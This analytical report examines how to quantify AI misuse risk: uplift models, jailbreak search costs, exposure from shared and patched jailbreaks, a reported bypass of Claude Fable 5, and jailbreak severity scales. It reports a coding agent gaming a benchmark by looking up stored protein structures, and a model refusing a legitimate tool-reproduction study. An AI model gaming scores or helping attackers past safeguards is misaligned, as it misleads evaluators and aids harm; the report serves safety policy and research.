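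States and similarly equipped groups may gain less from AI than novices in relative terms, because they are already capable, but more in absolute terms. In a hypothetical case, AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.2% to 1% and an expert group's from 10% to 12%. The novice's chance is five times as high as before and the group's only 1.2 times, but the group gains 2 percentage points and the novice only 0.8. A developer who fits one curve to both could get the total risk badly wrong. To avoid this, the developer can calculate the uplift for each type of attacker, with separate values for all seven inputs, and add the results.

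### What anyone has measured

Red-teaming measures only one of the seven inputs, E(r), and the part of E(r) that comes from account bans also relies on expert judgement. Capability tests give some evidence about p_pre. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices gives one point on each success curve, for harmless tasks. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience.

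Attackers' patience alone can change the estimated uplift severalfold. In the example with F = 60, the uplift is 0.30 points if 15% of attackers keep going for a year. It falls to 0.12 if 5% do and rises to 0.48 if 25% do, with the share who stop at 30 days adjusted to offset the change. More red-teaming would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about attackers and not about the safeguards.

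### Estimates for biological attacks

The most detailed public estimate of the other inputs for biology comes from Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers lone attackers, or very small groups, who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti estimates six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
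- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He draws on past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He considers a future AI system that enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. In his central estimate, this system would raise the share of science graduates who could make such a virus from 1% to 11%. He too expects AI to increase the number of attempts, and his central estimate is that the share of graduates who would try would double from 0.03 to 0.06 per million a year.

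The table gives his results and those of 11 reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions). Brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Baseline | With the AI system, no added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
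| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The central estimates are fairly close, but the upper end of Righetti's range for deaths with AI is about 250 times the lower end. If the AI system also helped attackers find new viruses, his central estimate would rise to 50,000 deaths. A model that holds the damage per success constant would leave out this increase.

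Righetti's central figures appear to be medians. If residual risk is defined as expected harm, the relevant average is the mean, which can be much higher than the median in a distribution this skewed. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude), his range implies a mean about four times the median. A developer who compared the median with a limit on expected deaths could therefore approve a system that breaches the limit.

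Righetti's figures describe an AI system without further safeguards, so they help to estimate p_pre but not E(r). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts that included safeguards. Their median estimate for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, it was 0.4% if developers kept the weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

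These measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or almost 90%. In the uplift model, protection against jailbreaks raises E(r), while screening makes attacks harder with or without AI and so lowers both success curves. Because the 0.4% covers the measures together, a developer couldn't use it to work out how much risk seven hours of expert red-teaming removes.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, conducted around the laboratory trial, forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 if 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks in a new trial, and 1.3% if half did. The forecast rose only about fourfold for a tenfold increase in successful novices, probably in part because it included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

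The forecasters' estimates of the risk varied widely around these medians. Before they learned the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. The evidence may have helped them agree, but people can also converge without becoming more accurate.

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) instead estimates the chance that each step in a model's written protocol would succeed, multiplies these chances together and weights the result by expected casualties. The formula has no term for time or safeguards, so a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find counts the same as one that takes five minutes. The formula also doesn't account for retries.

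### Estimates for cyberattacks

Past attacks provide much more data for cybercrime than for biology. Murray and colleagues used this data to set a baseline for each of their nine scenarios, and cybersecurity experts reviewed the baselines. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how they add the effect of AI to these baselines. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty, and a computer then draws many random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total risk.

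Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. This disagreement matters because the uplift model multiplies the whole result by attempts and damage. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline.

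For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model in place of human experts. In the scenario that both estimated, the experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the model did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. The estimated risk was higher with the AI models of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they estimate risk before safeguards, as Righetti does.

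Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do include access, but much more simply. They multiply the number of attacks, the chance of success, the harm per success and an "exposure scalar" that depends on how the model is released. The scalar is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. They chose the scalars themselves for illustration and describe them as the part of their model with the weakest evidence.

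A single multiplier also does not show which attackers a safeguard stops. In the worked example, safeguards with F = 60 leave 37% of the uplift overall, but they leave none for attackers who stop at 30 days and 62% for those who continue for a year. If the patient attackers are also the most skilled, 37% will understate the residual risk.

Even the baseline for cyberattacks is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimate global damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate, but the estimate covers the whole world and includes spending on defence. For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold.

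### Whether to publish a number

Anthropic similarly wrote in 2025 that it was "not currently feasible to make confident quantitative statements" about the risk of catastrophe from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons made with AI help, because there were no solid real-world statistics to base them on. It instead adopted a largely qualitative standard for its safeguards, identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way.

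The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports similar doubts among experts it consulted. The experts pointed to uncertain biological data, differences between places and environments, and the importance of unwritten practical knowledge, all of which make it harder to quantify uplift or establish a credible baseline. Many were still confident that developers and governments could reduce the risk now.

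Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. AISI likewise presents the model as one possible way to get from test results to a decision. Murray and colleagues add that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when they use words such as "significant".

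Anthropic's standard depends on the same judgements as the model. Whether 50 hours of work is a significant obstacle depends on how long attackers are prepared to continue and how much of the danger comes from the most patient ones. A developer who writes down f(t) has to state a view on both, which outsiders can then challenge. But a precise-looking result can give readers too much confidence, especially if the developer publishes it without a range.

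The objection is strongest when a developer uses the model to show that risk is below a fixed limit, as the safety case of Clymer and colleagues requires. They suggest choosing cautious values for uncertain inputs, but the inputs are multiplied together, so doubling each of five factors, for example, makes the result 32 times as high. They warn that overly conservative estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason.

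The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards on the same system, because a and D affect both results equally and cancel out. In the worked example, raising F from 6 to 60 days halves the uplift, regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success. The reduction still depends on the attackers' patience, but less than the level of risk does. It is 70% if 5% of attackers continue for a year and 41% if 25% do. A developer can use this comparison to decide whether stronger safeguards are worth their cost, even without agreement on the number of attempts.

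For a release decision, the developer needs to show whether the conclusion holds across the whole range of plausible inputs. If even the highest estimate is below the limit, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If the limit falls inside the range, the calculation alone cannot determine the decision, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the worse possibilities. For the unsafeguarded system in Righetti's model, this would be true of any limit between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year.

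## Sharing, patching and switching to other models after release

A limited number of testers measure how hard a model is to break before release. Once it is released, far more people look for jailbreaks, and anyone who finds one can share it. The developer can also fix the jailbreaks it learns about. A pre-release estimate that a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find may therefore be much too high for an attacker who copies someone else's, and too low for one who has to start again after every fix.

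Suppose a red team searches for 1,000 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the true rate of discovery could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours. If 20,000 curious users then search for two hours each, their 40,000 hours could yield up to 120 discoveries, assuming they are as skilled as the testers. As Clymer and colleagues point out, finders who intend no harm still add to the risk if they share what they find.

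Public claims are an unreliable measure of how many jailbreaks are in circulation. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Counting every such claim would overstate the number of jailbreaks, and limiting the count to claims that developers confirm could understate it.

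### Exposure

Exposure is the time a working jailbreak stays usable, multiplied by the number of dangerous actors who have it. Its unit is the actor-day. Over a year,

exposure = jailbreaks found × dangerous actors who get each one × days each stays usable

The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that everyone who gets a jailbreak has it from the first day.

| Case | Jailbreaks a year | Actors who get each | Days usable | Actor-days a year |
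|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| Twice as many discoveries | 8 | 5 | 10 | 400 |
| Finders post them publicly | 4 | 25 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Slow patching | 4 | 5 | 60 | 1,200 |
| All three changes | 8 | 25 | 60 | 12,000 |

The number of hours a red team spends helps predict only the first factor. The other two depend on what people do with the attacks they find and how quickly the developer reacts.

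Fast patching helps even more if a jailbreak spreads gradually. If one more dangerous actor gets it every two days, exposure after T days is about T²/4 actor-days. Exposure is then 25 actor-days if the patch takes 10 days and 400 if it takes 40. Taking four times as long to patch makes exposure 16 times as high.

Equal exposure doesn't always mean equal risk. One person who keeps a jailbreak secret for 200 days has the same total exposure as 20 people who each have one for 10 days. If a weapons project needs months of advice, only the first person has enough time. If the harm is a cyberattack that takes a day, the 20 people are probably more dangerous.

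### How long a jailbreak stays usable

A jailbreak stays usable until the developer notices and fixes it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. These times don't include the period before the developer notices the jailbreak. If the developer discovers a jailbreak after 60 days and takes five days to fix it, the jailbreak is usable for 65 days.

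To notice jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic relies on its bounty programme, slower classifiers that recheck traffic, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. These firms also look for leaked keys, especially from customers exempt from Anthropic's classifiers. A widely shared jailbreak is easier to notice than a secret one, so the jailbreaks that reach the most people may also stop working soonest.

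The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case patches jailbreaks faster than Anthropic does. It retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every question answered before the first daily update, so during testing the developer updates the safeguards after every three answers, the most a novice is assumed to need in a day, or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make several variants of each one and give them to different testers to get more data on how well patching works.

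This test underestimates the risk from an attacker who can write the questions in advance. They could collect 40 answers on the day they get the jailbreak and work from them for months, so a patch the next morning would come too late. Patching limits the harm much more if each question depends on the result of the last experiment, which Anthropic thinks is likely for non-experts.

### The response simulation

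Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a deployed model's safeguards suddenly fail. In each run, novices start their attempts at random times and make slow progress against working safeguards. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available to all novices. Those partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as someone using an unsafeguarded model. The simulation averages many runs to estimate how the yearly risk changes.

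With the example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold. The researchers assumed that the developer would correct the problem within one month, so they concluded that it would act soon enough. If the developer could not repair the safeguards in that time, it could restrict access to the model.

The three months and the one month are both illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the response time arbitrary, and the three months depend on how far below the threshold the risk started and how quickly novices make progress. The one-month response also begins only when the developer notices the danger. If that takes two months, the response ends just as the risk reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 1 to 10 days would leave more time, but a fix that takes several months would come too late, and the developer would have to restrict access.

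The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner. The published pseudo-code also appears to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. That error would exaggerate the risk, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that one month is fast enough.

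The argument fails if an attacker can cause great harm within days of getting the jailbreak. For example, an AI agent could complete an intrusion before the developer fixes the jailbreak, even if the fix takes only a day. To prevent such harms, the developer has to block the jailbreak at the first attempt or limit in advance who can use the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a frontier model to go offline three days after its release because of a reported bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted cyber defence partners. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also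 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

On June 12, after learning of Amazon's findings, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

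By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more harmless coding requests, so a developer can't keep adding such fixes without making the model less useful. The 99% figure is also a static result for one known technique.

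Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, but that included a review with the government as well as the work on the classifier, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's usual estimate of 1 to 10 days. The shutdown does show that a developer can end all access almost immediately, which is the last resort that Clymer and colleagues rely on, though it also cuts off every legitimate user.

Anthropic argues that the bypass added little danger. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If this is right, suspending Fable 5 removed almost no risk from the reported technique, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

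### Access gates and knowledge removal on one scale

An evaluator can also use the evasion cost curve to compare removing knowledge from an open-weight model with using a gate. Removal delays an attacker only once, while they relearn the knowledge, whereas a gate adds some time to every answer and makes the attacker search for a new jailbreak after each patch.

In an invented example, finding a jailbreak takes two days and each answer takes another 0.1 day. The developer patches the jailbreak after every 20 answers. Relearning takes 15 days, most of which the attacker spends finding and checking training data. The table gives the total delay in days.

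| Answers needed | Gate, attacker finds every jailbreak | Gate, others supply the jailbreaks | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

The gate delays an attacker working alone more than knowledge removal does if the project needs more than 70 answers. For shorter projects, knowledge removal causes the longer delay. If others supply the jailbreaks, the threshold rises to 150 answers.

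The comparison depends heavily on the 15-day figure. The work takes little computation, as Maiwald and colleagues found for protein models, so someone who already has suitable data and the skill to train a model might need only a day. The gate would then be at least as strong a barrier in every row of the table.

A gate and open weights differ in more than delay. A developer can ban somebody who attacks a gate, but nobody monitors a person who runs open weights on their own computer. The developer also can't recall the weights or patch the copies people already have. Someone who has relearned the knowledge can publish the retrained model, so everyone else can skip the 15 days.

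Exposure therefore keeps growing after an open-weight release. If one more dangerous actor gets a retrained copy each month, the total after three years is about 20,000 actor-days. The starting case for the gate, at 200 actor-days a year, would reach 600 over the same period.

Knowledge removal, unlike a gate, still somewhat delays an attacker who steals the weights. It also helps when the developer has not yet patched a public jailbreak. A developer that keeps its weights private can use both safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past the gate can extract little about the subject and can't retrain the model. However, removal also deprives legitimate researchers of the knowledge, unless the developer keeps a second model for them.

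### The cheapest adequate route

An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The delay that matters for risk is the shortest one among all the models good enough for the attacker's purpose:

delay = the smallest of E₁(r), E₂(r), E₃(r) and so on

Each E is the evasion cost curve of one adequate model. In the earlier worked example of the uplift model, a six-day search for a jailbreak left an uplift of 0.59 percentage points per attempt, and a 60-day search left 0.30. If one model takes six days to jailbreak and an equally capable one takes 60, attackers can choose the first and get the 0.59-point uplift. The second model's developer could extend the 60 days to 600 without reducing the total risk.

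Real models differ enough for this to matter. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks for some commercial models at a few hundred dollars each and none for others. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI said in December 2025 that robustness usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and had seen less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones.

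Open-weight models also limit how long a gate on a closed model can keep a capability from attackers. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current lag continues and the open models have no effective safeguards, even a perfect gate on a new cyber capability delays attackers by four to seven months. At an assumed rate of five attempts a year, attackers would make two or three attempts in that time. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

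These results apply to cyber tasks, and the lag in biology may differ. In a joint assessment with its American counterpart, AISI also found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading US closed models on cyber capability. But the lag gives no protection against an attacker for whom a year-old model is good enough, because an open equivalent is already available.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

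Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish a paper about a tool but withhold its code and weights, for commercial reasons or to limit misuse. An attacker could get around this by building a substitute. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, which write and run programs largely by themselves, could help people modify such tools or build harmful ones.

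In *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues from AISI and SecureBio tested how well coding agents can do this. They used three tools for ordinary scientific work: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given structure; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and an unnamed closed-source tool that designs molecules. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and the tool's training data, but no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper about the tool.

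The researchers then scored the agent's version on one measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table gives averages over three attempts.

| Coding agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Closed tool, abstract only | Closed tool, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 101.6% | 100.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 100.8% | 99.5% |
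| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 100.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 100.5% | 99.9% |

Every agent matched or nearly matched the closed tool on this measure, at an average cost of about $13 per attempt, compared with about $19 for ProteinMPNN. Withholding the full paper lowered the average ProteinMPNN score by only 5 to 9 points and made no clear difference for the closed tool. A developer who publishes just an abstract may therefore gain little protection.

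No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it looked up known protein structures in a table it had built instead of building a model that generates new ones. A tester who checked only the main score would have wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt and averaged 23% with the full paper. Nearly all the structures from its two best attempts lacked a common feature of natural proteins that 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100 structures had. Attempts cost about $31 on average.

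An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it knew which measure counted and could optimise for it, while the original developers had other aims. For the closed tool, the measure was the share of valid molecules, which left little room to improve. The researchers also found moderate evidence that the agents remembered published code for the other two tools.

The agents' biggest advantage was having the training data. If a tool's developer keeps the data secret, or if collecting it takes months of laboratory work, an agent can't rebuild the tool for $20. The study therefore weakens the case for relying on secret methods, but does not show that restricting access to data is useless.

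Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Four other leading agents, two of them open-weight, attempted it, so a determined user could still have gotten this help by switching models.

### Two ways to count added risk

One argument from substitution is that releasing another model adds little risk if attackers can already use an equally good alternative. Anthropic applies this reasoning to Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It tries to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find vulnerabilities that those models can find, because defenders can then fix them.

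But every developer can use the same argument. Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% without AI and 3% with either of two equally capable models. Withdrawing one model doesn't change that 3% while the other remains available, so each developer can truthfully claim to add no risk, even though the two models together raise the attacker's chance by 2 percentage points.

The answer depends on the baseline, meaning the tools that attackers are assumed to have without the model. Anthropic has used two baselines. In its 2025 safeguards report, it counted the harm that highly capable AI systems add when attackers otherwise have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. With this fixed baseline, a developer can't use a competitor's recent release as an excuse. But the baseline attributes the full 2 points to each of the two developers in the example, for a total of 4, and it may require safeguards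 that no longer stop anyone.

In a 2026 proposal for judging how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic instead compares the jailbroken model with the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a real advantage, but it would give them none now because every scanner detects the vulnerability.

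A baseline that moves with what other released models can do is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but as a standard for release it becomes looser when other developers are careless. If a competitor releases a weakly guarded model that finds difficult vulnerabilities, the same ability in Fable 5 no longer counts as a special danger, even though attackers as a whole have become more capable.

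An official who can control only one model should ask how much risk would remain if that model were unavailable. An official who sets rules for all developers should compare the risk with all the developers' models available to the risk with none, since the rules could strengthen the weakest safeguards too. In the example, the first official would find that the model adds no risk, the second would find that all the models together add 2 points, and each would be right for their own decision.

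Some protective measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage it does, even if the attacker switches to a less protected model. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

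## Severity scales and standards that do not compute a risk

Someone who distrusts the inputs to an uplift model still has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first and whether an AI model's safeguards are good enough for release. A severity scale helps with the first decision by ranking jailbreaks. For the second, a company or regulator can set a standard that safeguards must meet, without estimating expected harm.

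### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

When the US government and Anthropic disagreed about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed way to describe the severity of the reported bypass. CNAS, an American security think tank, reports in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic outlined a severity scale on June 30 and later published a fuller draft, which it is developing with other companies.

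The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
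| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

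Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could be very valuable to an expert hacker but hard to use. If a jailbreak produces many false leads that only an expert can sort out, Anthropic rates its capability gain lower.

A reviewer scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The reviewer may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because one output is very dangerous, no fix will be available soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

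In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same model output would have provided a real capability gain in December 2021, but the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 now that every scanner detects the vulnerability. The jailbreak gets this rating even if it is public and works on the first try.

The Fable 5 bypass would probably also score at or near zero for capability gain, if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do the same things. A finding that led the government to impose export controls would then have ranked near the bottom of the scale. But a shared scale might not have settled the dispute, since the two sides could have disagreed about the capability gain instead.

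### What adding the scores assumes

The four scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring the distance between them. Adding the scores treats a point on one axis as equal to a point on any other.

Adding the scores would be correct if every point multiplied the risk by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. For example, if each point meant ten times the risk, a total of 6 would always mean ten times the risk of a total of 5. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", but describes each level only as several times more serious than the last.

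The worked example of the uplift model suggests that a point on one axis does not affect risk as much as a point on another. In that example, a public jailbreak left an uplift of 0.64 percentage points per attempt, compared with 0.30 when each attacker had to search for 60 days. This difference covers roughly the whole discoverability axis, from months of work to public, but only about doubles the risk. A jailbreak with ten times the uplift would raise the risk tenfold. Discoverability could matter more than this because publication might also attract new attackers, which the example leaves out, but it would still be a coincidence if a point on each axis had the same effect.

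The rule about zero capability gain agrees with the uplift model. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it adds no risk, however many people have it. But it is hard to tell when the gain is really zero. A scanner and a jailbroken model may find the same vulnerability, but the model may also explain it to someone who couldn't have used the scanner's report.

A zero on another axis shouldn't end the scoring. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but it could do enormous damage if the vulnerability is in widely used software. If only a trusted researcher knows a jailbreak, no attacker can use it today, but somebody else may find it tomorrow. It makes sense to fix it quickly, so its severity level can reasonably be higher than its current risk.

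The CJS scale and the uplift model can rank the same jailbreaks differently, because Anthropic gives more weight to helping experts. Suppose one jailbreak raises the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 15% for 20 experts, and another raises it from 0.1% to 0.5% for 5,000 novices. If each person makes one attempt, the first adds one successful attack and the second adds 20. The first would score higher on CJS for capability gain, and would rank at least as high overall if the other scores were equal. The uplift model would rank the second higher, unless an expert's attack does more than 20 times as much damage as a novice's. CJS has no separate score for damage or for the number of attackers.

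The rule that reviewers can only raise a level makes the scale cautious. Suppose ten jailbreaks all belong at CJS-2, but the initial scoring puts three at CJS-1 and three at CJS-3. Reviewers who notice all six errors can correct only the three that are too low, so the average ends up at 2.3. The rule stops a developer from arguing a finished score down under commercial pressure, but not from scoring capability gain low initially.

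Averages of levels are also misleading because a more serious set of jailbreaks can have a lower average. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 and nine CJS-1 jailbreaks are together more than twice as serious as ten CJS-2 jailbreaks. Yet their average level is only 1.3, compared with 2 for the CJS-2 set.

### Later versions and rival scales

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for all developers. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework aims to provide a common way to measure how serious an attempt to bypass cybersecurity safeguards is. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it has four scores, each from 0 to 3, that closely match Anthropic's axes. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical.

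The main change makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. With simple addition, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three scores would total 10. One that scores 3 for capability gain and 2, 1 and 1 on the others would total only 7, although it gives attackers far more capability. A ceiling can keep the first jailbreak from outranking the second just because it is public and easy to use.

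The new capability score seems to combine two different comparisons. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a 0 means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while a 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. If the model without safeguards is no better than existing tools, a perfect jailbreak would fit the descriptions of both 0 and 3.

Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but through ordinary policies and security ratings. The meaning of zero will also change as tools improve. Any fixed limit on cyber capability has the same problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a capability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice. The forum is taking comments on the rating framework until December 21 and advises against relying on it before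 then.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's outline with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines largely by these scores, which don't show whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach with a decision procedure that uses more context. A separate system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Nobody has built an equivalent for jailbreaks, and building one would require records of real misuse, which developers mostly keep private.

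According to the same article, Anthropic's four criteria leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers. The article also argues that companies shouldn't own the scale others use to judge their products, and prefers a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. The writer is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project, but the companies do have a conflict of interest.

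CNAS proposes that two US government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and rate it on universality, depth, the danger of what it unlocks, and how many people can obtain it. Depth, which CJS doesn't score separately, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agents. The time needed to extend it is the relevant figure for an attacker who wants an agent to carry out an intrusion.

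### The "significant obstacles" standard

Ranking jailbreaks doesn't show whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic had to answer that question in May 2025 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required safeguards that would make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" dangerous capabilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way.

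Anthropic considered two stricter interpretations of the standard, that it must guard against every path to harm or that it must stop every attempt, and rejected both as out of proportion to the benefit. When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it argued that the standard was mainly meant to end that.

To show that it had met the standard, Anthropic examined seven ways someone might get sustained help. It gave most attention to a publicly known universal jailbreak that preserves the model's ability. It expected such a jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, mainly because red-teamers had found very few, the classifiers block such a narrow range of topics that most users have little reason to look for one, and the company could notice and fix those that appeared.

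Anthropic had some evidence for the last reason. It used a language model to write variations on attacks from the first half of an earlier red-teaming exercise, then trained a classifier on them. Attacks from the second half succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another hour or two to evaluate, though putting it into use could take days. On a set of advanced biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

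The forecast that a public jailbreak will work on one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year, can be checked, but it isn't a level of risk. An attacker who has written all the questions in advance needs only one such day, so limited availability mainly hinders attackers who have to keep asking new ones.

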